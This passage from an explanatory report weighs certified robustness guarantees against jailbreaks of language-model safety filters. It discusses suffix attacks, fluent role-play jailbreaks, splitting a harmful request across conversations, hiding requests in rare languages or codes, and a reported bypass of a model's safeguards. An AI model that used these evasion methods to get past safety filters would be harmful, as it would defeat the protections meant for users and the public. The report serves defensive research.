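| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

This suggests that much of the fragility measured in BERT came from texts with a different meaning. It doesn't show that BERT withstands all real synonyms. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted many swaps that score below these limits, so the stricter set leaves out real variants. These measurements illustrate the trade-off in step 4 of the sceptic's argument, since a stricter limit admits fewer texts with a different meaning but excludes more with the same meaning.

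*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people could write a substantial number of meaning-preserving attacks by swapping words. The human-written texts read no more naturally than those of the best programs and preserved sentiment no better, but people needed far fewer attempts to find them.

### When an imperfect set is good enough

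A certificate for a set of swaps also holds for every subset of it. If Jia and colleagues certify a review against all their listed swaps, the guarantee covers the swaps that keep the review's meaning, even if the lists also contain some that change it. But a classifier that correctly changes its label for one of the latter can't be certified on that review.

Even rare bad swaps matter, because a word-swap set contains every combination of the allowed swaps. A review with 100 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 800 possible single swaps. If one swap in 1,000 changes the correct label, and these swaps are spread at random, the chance that this review has none is 0.999^800, or about 45%. Swaps that are harmless separately can also change the correct label when combined. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that human judges found the sentiment unchanged after a synonym swap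 for 85% of original texts, but for only 71% of texts that a program had already altered.

Shorter, human-checked lists would reduce the problem but would leave out more variants. For many uses, a guarantee against common typos or a few hundred vetted synonyms is still worth having, provided that nobody describes it as a guarantee against all paraphrases.

Some tasks can avoid the trade-off by decree, as with Quine's abbreviations. A hospital can rule that "BP" means "blood pressure" in its notes, and a machine's manual can rule that "stop" and "halt" are the same command. Sameness of meaning is then exact and transitive, and a certificate needs almost no mathematics. Let n(x) be a program that rewrites each text in a standard form, and let the classifier be f(x) = g(n(x)), where g can be any model. If two texts have the same standard form, then

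n(x) = n(x′), so f(x) = g(n(x)) = g(n(x′)) = f(x′).

This is the grouping baseline again, but with decreed synonyms, chains do no harm.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Research on images shaped the idea that an attack must be invisible. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states this requirement for text too, and explains that researchers use automatic similarity measures because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. But a changed word is always visible. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants marked 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones.

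Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want. Whether an attacker needs to be subtle depends on who reads the text. Fake news has to convince people, so clumsy wording can defeat its purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues reasonably discount clumsily worded attacks, except against systems with no human reader. A chatbot's safety filter often has no human reader, and an obviously gibberish suffix can still get past it.

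For such systems, a defender can define the set by what an attacker can type, for example "any 20 tokens at the end". This set is exact, and nobody has to decide whether the added tokens mean anything. The harmful request is usually still there, so the label "harmful" is still correct.

Meaning matters again when the limit allows enough edits to change the request, as when a few added words made the question about breaking into a car innocent. The estimates of Chen, Wei and colleagues showed that the limit has to be very low for substitutions. A defender can set a limit without a theory of meaning but needs human judgement to choose a sensible one.

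### Letting a model decide what means the same

A defender can also let a second model, S, define the set:

B(x) = all texts x′ with S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Anyone can check exactly whether a text belongs to the set by running S on it and the original text and comparing the score with the cutoff ε. The set can include rewordings that no list of synonyms would produce. But the certificate covers changes that preserve meaning only to the extent that S measures similarity of meaning accurately.

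In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) attacked models used to judge whether two texts have the same meaning. One of these models, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores two sentences by the angle between their embeddings, so identical sentences score 1. Morris replaced words with their antonyms and looked for texts that still scored high. "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", with a score of 0.93. Changing "please", "love" and "young" to "displease", "hate" and "old" in a negative film review gave a score of 0.92, while a fairly faithful rewording of the same review scored 0.96.

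TextFooler requires a score of only about 0.88, so it would accept both antonym texts. The stricter cutoff of 0.98 would reject them but would also reject the faithful rewording. A cutoff of 0.95 separates these three examples, but it would not work for every text. Morris notes that a single swap affects the score less as the text gets longer, so reversing one decisive sentence in a long review might barely lower the score.

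In these tests, attacks still succeeded less than half as often against the encoder as against the classifiers. But Morris tried only antonyms, so the encoder probably has other weaknesses. A more capable language model would presumably judge meaning better, but the user would still have to trust its answers.

A guarantee for every text that scores above the cutoff is also hard to prove, because nobody can list all those texts. If the classifier takes the same embeddings as the judge as input, a verifier can cover the whole set at once. For embeddings of length 1, a score of at least 0.98 means a distance of at most √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, so the embeddings lie in a small ball. The methods from the previous section then apply, but they still have the embedding gap. No known method covers such a set for a classifier that takes the words themselves as input.

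### Hard cases

Adding "not" takes one edit, so a certificate that covers any one inserted word also covers some reversals of meaning. A defender could forbid edits that add or remove a listed negation, but the list would also need "hardly", "fails to" and "anything but", and it would never be complete. Fixed lists of word swaps avoid the problem only if they contain no antonyms.

Because of irony, "Just what the world needed, another sequel" may be sincere from a fan and scornful from a critic. The words are identical, so no set of texts can separate the two meanings. Including the rest of the review in x often shows which meaning is intended, but when it doesn't, the text has no single correct label for a certificate to preserve.

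The doses "10 mg" and "100 mg" differ by one character but tenfold in amount, while "10 mg" and "0.01 g" differ by several characters and mean the same. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to meaning here. A program can instead convert every dose to milligrams before the model reads it, which identifies exactly which written doses are equivalent. The conversion doesn't determine whether 11 mg instead of 10 mg matters to the patient, which depends on the drug.

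Whether two phrases mean the same thing can depend on dialect. "Quite good" is warmer praise from many American speakers than from many British ones. A defender can write separate synonym lists for each variety of English, but a filter seldom has data on where the writer comes from. If the task is to identify the writer's dialect, replacing a word with even a perfect synonym from another dialect can change the correct label.

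A sentence and its French translation may have no words in common, so an edit limit loose enough to allow the translation would also allow almost any text of similar length. A defender can instead choose one translation program and 50 languages, then run the classifier on all 50 translations. This gives an exact answer for those 50 texts but doesn't guarantee anything about a translation that a person words differently.

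A harmful request can be split into harmless questions. A burglar could ask a chatbot in separate conversations how a certain lock works, how quickly alarm companies respond and when people in a certain town go on holiday. A filter would correctly label each question safe, and all three labels could have valid certificates, but the burglar would still get everything needed. The harm depends on the combination of questions and their purpose, so a set of variants of one message can't describe it. Treating a whole conversation as the input x helps only if the questions arrive in the same conversation, and someone would still have to define which combinations are harmful.

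### What can be specified at present

The table lists the main kinds of set, with the methods that can prove something about them.

| Set | Exact? | Do all members deserve the same label? | Available proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed abbreviations, units and number formats | yes | yes, by convention | rewrite in a standard form |
| Word swaps from fixed lists | yes | mostly, if people have checked the lists | interval bounds or voting |
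| Any edits up to a limit | yes | only if the limit is small | voting |
| Added tokens up to a limit | yes | usually, for harmful requests | erase-and-check |
| Outputs of a fixed translation or rewording program | yes | if the program is reliable | run the model on each one |
| Texts above a similarity cutoff | yes | if the judge is reliable | embedding regions, for small classifiers |
| All paraphrases of a text | no | yes, for most tasks | none |
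| All ways to pursue a harmful purpose | no | disputed at the edges | none |

The last two rows describe what people usually mean by a model that is robust to rewording. Nobody has an exact definition of either set. The only way to test whether an unusual paraphrase or a borderline request belongs is to ask people, and they sometimes disagree.

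## What certificates contribute to the safety of large language models

Developers test safety filters by attacking them, but attackers have repeatedly broken defences that passed such tests. The argument for putting certified filters in front of deployed models is that a proof covers every input in its perturbation set, including inputs from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and others tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The papers presenting those defences had reported failure rates close to zero.

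Testing can miss failures even when there are few prompts to try. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of those cases. A tester could run all 4,096 prompts here, but could not run every prompt a user might type.

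Certificates also hold against future attacks, within limits. A better search program than GCG would gain nothing against erase-and-check if its suffixes were no longer than the certified length.

A certificate makes a chat model safer only if real attacks fall inside the certified set and the filter catches the harmful request in its unaltered form. The false alarm rate and the amount of computation must also be low enough for practical use, and the certified decision must be the one that prevents the harm.

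### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit that bears mainly on whether real attacks fall inside the certified set. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without six defences that act on the input. This gave 13,800 records, of which 7,800 concern single prompts. The prompts are fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, with no clear point where the attack begins. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption each defence relies on and what the data should look like if that assumption failed.

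The table shows how often a single prompt produced a harmful answer. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, including nearly 90% of GCG strings.

| Defence | Phi-4 14B | Granite 4.1 30B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
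| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence.

SmoothLLM's formula assumes that an attack stops working once a few characters change. A role-play scenario still makes sense when a tenth of its characters are wrong, so the noise almost never breaks the attack, and voting over ten noisy copies adds almost no protection. The rise on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, might mean that noise disturbs the wording that normally triggers a refusal, as Pratap and colleagues suggest. It might also be due to chance, because the p-value is about 0.03 and about one result that strong would be expected by chance across 30 pairs of model and defence.

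Erase-and-check works only if the attack is in a suffix that it can remove. In an audit, it could erase up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths. In each of the 1,800 records, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all safe or all unsafe. If the attacks had been in suffixes, erasing more should have exposed some of the harmful requests.

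The flat success rate is good evidence that these prompts had no suffix to erase, but other parts of the audit are harder to interpret. In 283 records every shortened version was labelled unsafe, yet the paper counts 91 of those records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version, so it should have blocked all 91, which would have lowered attack success to about 8%. Perhaps the auditors' program used a different rule, or "unsafe" describes the chat model's answers rather than the filter's verdicts.

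Attack success also rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Both defenses only block prompts, so neither can make an attack succeed. Answers probably varied from run to run, or the set-ups differed in some other way, so gaps of two or three points between the averages mean little.

This is all consistent with erase-and-check's theorem. When the whole prompt expresses the harmful request, the added suffix has length zero, and the theorem still guarantees detection if the filter flags the full prompt. So if a fluent jailbreak gets through a correct implementation, the filter must have failed to flag it.

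### Which attacks cost least

Suffixes do not appear to be attackers' best option, which makes a certificate against them less valuable. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three kinds of attack need. On Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on half of the harmful requests after an average of 23 trillion arithmetic operations per request. GCG, which searches for an effective suffix, needed 400 trillion to reach the same success rate. After ten steps, the templates had succeeded on 94% of requests and GCG on 73%.

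GCG also needs the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their leading models. An attacker can optimise a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one, but in a simulation that used another open model as the target, only 15% of requests succeeded. A suffix certificate therefore blocks a method that takes more effort and works less often than the templates, which attackers can still use.

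The gap was wider for larger models. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation GCG needed rose twentyfold, compared with 2.8 times for templates. If this trend continues, optimised suffixes will matter even less for the biggest models, but three sizes from one model family are weak evidence that it will.

### Certified radii and the length of real prompts

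Half of a prompt in the audit averaged 198 tokens, so full prompts averaged about 396. Erase-and-check's usual limit of 20 tokens is about 5% of that length. Chen, Wei and colleagues certified a filter built on GPT-4o against an average of two changed tokens, though on much shorter prompts. Wrapping a 16-token request in a 380-token story goes far beyond the edits that either certificate covers, and usually puts text on both sides of the request.

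A defender could extend erase-and-check to such prompts by running the filter on every unbroken stretch of up to 30 tokens, which takes 11,445 checks for a 396-token prompt. If the story contains a request of up to 30 tokens word for word, one of the stretches is that request, and the original proof applies. But the filter would also flag a crime novel or a news report if any sentence in it sounded harmful on its own, and an attacker could avoid detection by rewording the request. The defender cannot expand the set to include all rewordings, because no one can fully specify which texts have "the same meaning".

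The certified models are also small, and far less capable than the models that most need protection. The largest model with a proof covering the whole network is GPT-2 small, and most of the certified safety filters have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and than all but the most skilled people.

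A filter can be smaller than the chat model it protects, because it is a separate model and its certificate holds whatever chat model it is used with. A gap in understanding is a more serious problem than the difference in size. If the chat model can follow a rare language, a home-made code or a long technical argument that the filter can't, an attacker can write the request that way. The filter then labels the original prompt safe, so there is no "harmful" label for a certificate to protect.

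### When the correct label is in dispute

An incident in June 2026 involved a request that was hard to classify even without disguise. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for general use. By June 12, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

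Security staff ask questions every day to protect their own systems, and an attacker could use the same answers to break into someone else's. A certificate can't determine which label is right for such a request, and certifying the wrong one would extend the mistake to every variant the certificate covers.

To deal with the uncertainty, Anthropic's classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous or ambiguous, as well as some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only tasks in the margin. This margin resembles a certified radius, but it is measured in likely harm instead of edits, and nobody has proved how wide it is.

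A classifier can also check the chat model's answer. This makes some disguises useless, because a harmful answer may be easy to recognise even when the question wasn't. Smoothing could certify an answer's label against a few changed words, but an attacker changes the answer through the prompt, not by editing it directly. A prompt might ask the chat model to write the whole answer in an unusual form, which could change every token. Small edits therefore describe attacks on the answer no better than they describe attacks on the prompt.

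### What laboratories use instead

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow. Meanwhile, laboratories rely on trained classifiers and on people who try to break them.

The best-documented example is *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, then used a language model to turn the list into many training examples in different styles and languages. They used these examples to train one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the chat model generated them, so that the system could stop an answer partway through. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to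 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by about 24%.

Testers had also spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a range of forbidden answers. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result is weaker evidence about the later version. In February 2025 Anthropic put the improved system online for anyone to attack. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

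The January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, describes a system that runs a light first check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation and reads the prompt and answer together. The system refused about one in 2,000 requests on ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. The evidence for its strength again comes from testing, which totaled more than 1,700 hours.

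Certified filters are far from matching these refusal rates and computing requirements. Erase-and-check with Llama 2 passed more than 97% of harmless prompts, which still allows up to 60 times as many refusals as one in 2,000, although the two tests used different prompts. Voting is even slower. Pratap and colleagues calculate that, at their chosen error rate, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show that most copies would get the same label. Six copies aren't enough to guarantee the label against any changed words, and the radii in the literature require thousands of copies or more.

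Anthropic says that testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and its own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The system sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm does much less harm than a refusal would. A certified filter could use the same arrangement.

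Hours of testing can't be converted into a probability that the next attack will fail. They show that finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort for people like the testers, using the methods they tried. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic benefits from a favourable reading of both results, although it reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and also found them very strong. Despite these weaknesses, the evidence concerns the attacks that deployed models face, including fluent prompts, which no certificate covers.

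### The political demand for guarantees

On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Accounts differ on what the government wanted in return. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote the next day that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the reported jailbreak. Later in June, *Wired* reported a much broader demand, that Anthropic block all jailbreaks. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarises the *Wired* report but wrongly describes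 Fable as unreleased at the time, so it is weak evidence for the exact terms.

The outcome was closer to what Sacks described. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards. It had argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became a general rule, no leading company could release anything.

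No existing certificate can guarantee that a language model blocks all jailbreaks. Such a guarantee would have to cover every prompt and would require an exact definition of a harmful answer. The limits of Emde and colleagues hold for every prompt, but they apply to individual answers and don't bound the total chance of a harmful one. Feng and Stiller prove that even with an exact definition and a maximum prompt length, exact certification of a deterministic model is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast for every such model unless P = NP.

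Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof, publicised by NIST, the US standards agency, applies reasoning that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and that adding more rules still leaves some unproved.

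The theorem can apply only to systems that remain useful, because a system that refuses every prompt can't be jailbroken. Real models also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite, whereas Gödel's argument requires infinitely many statements. The theorem is compatible with certificates for limited sets, such as all suffixes of up to 20 tokens. It is a good reason not to promise complete robustness, but it does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, and NIST notes that it does not give attackers a method of attack.

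Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one is found, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend the same goal and measure those resources in computation.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Its criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A certified radius does not measure any of these. The Amazon finding was minor by the first criterion, because every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

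### Where certificates already help

Certificates suit tasks in which small edits are a realistic attack and do not change the correct label. Malware detection is the clearest case, because an altered program must still work and a malicious program with a few changed bytes is still malicious. Spam filtering is similar. RS-Del on malware and CERT-ED on spam both gave useful radii with little loss of accuracy. An attacker can still rewrite the email or rebuild the program, but that takes more work than changing a few words or bytes.

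Certificates are also useful for narrow systems. A company that uses a language model to sort customers' messages into ten categories can certify it against common typos and a short list of checked synonyms. The company is mostly worried about accidental errors, which are much more likely than attacks to stay within the certified set of changes.

Certificates can also serve as regression tests as safety filters are continually updated. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 known harmful prompts, of which the old filter flags 950. A retrained filter flags 960 but misses 15 that the old one caught. When the filter is used inside erase-and-check, each of those 15 prompts loses its guarantee of being flagged despite any added suffix of up to 20 tokens. The developer can find these losses by running the new filter once on each prompt.

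When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the filter until it flags that prompt. If the filter runs inside erase-and-check, the same theorem guarantees that the procedure also flags every version of the prompt with up to 20 tokens added at the end, so an attacker has to alter the prompt itself or append more than 20 tokens. The developer would still need to measure false alarms again after each retraining.

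Certified filters can also be one layer among several. Anthropic already combines classifiers with a model trained to refuse, and later searches usage records for signs of misuse. Another layer helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the others miss. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 5% still do.

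Suppose a fifth of attacks use short suffixes and existing filters miss 5% of every kind of attack. Adding a layer that reliably stopped all short suffixes would cut the share of attacks that get through from 5% to 4%. The gain might shrink over time, because attackers could move to templates, which already take less effort. Even then, the developer's testers could stop searching for short suffixes and spend those hours on fluent prompts.
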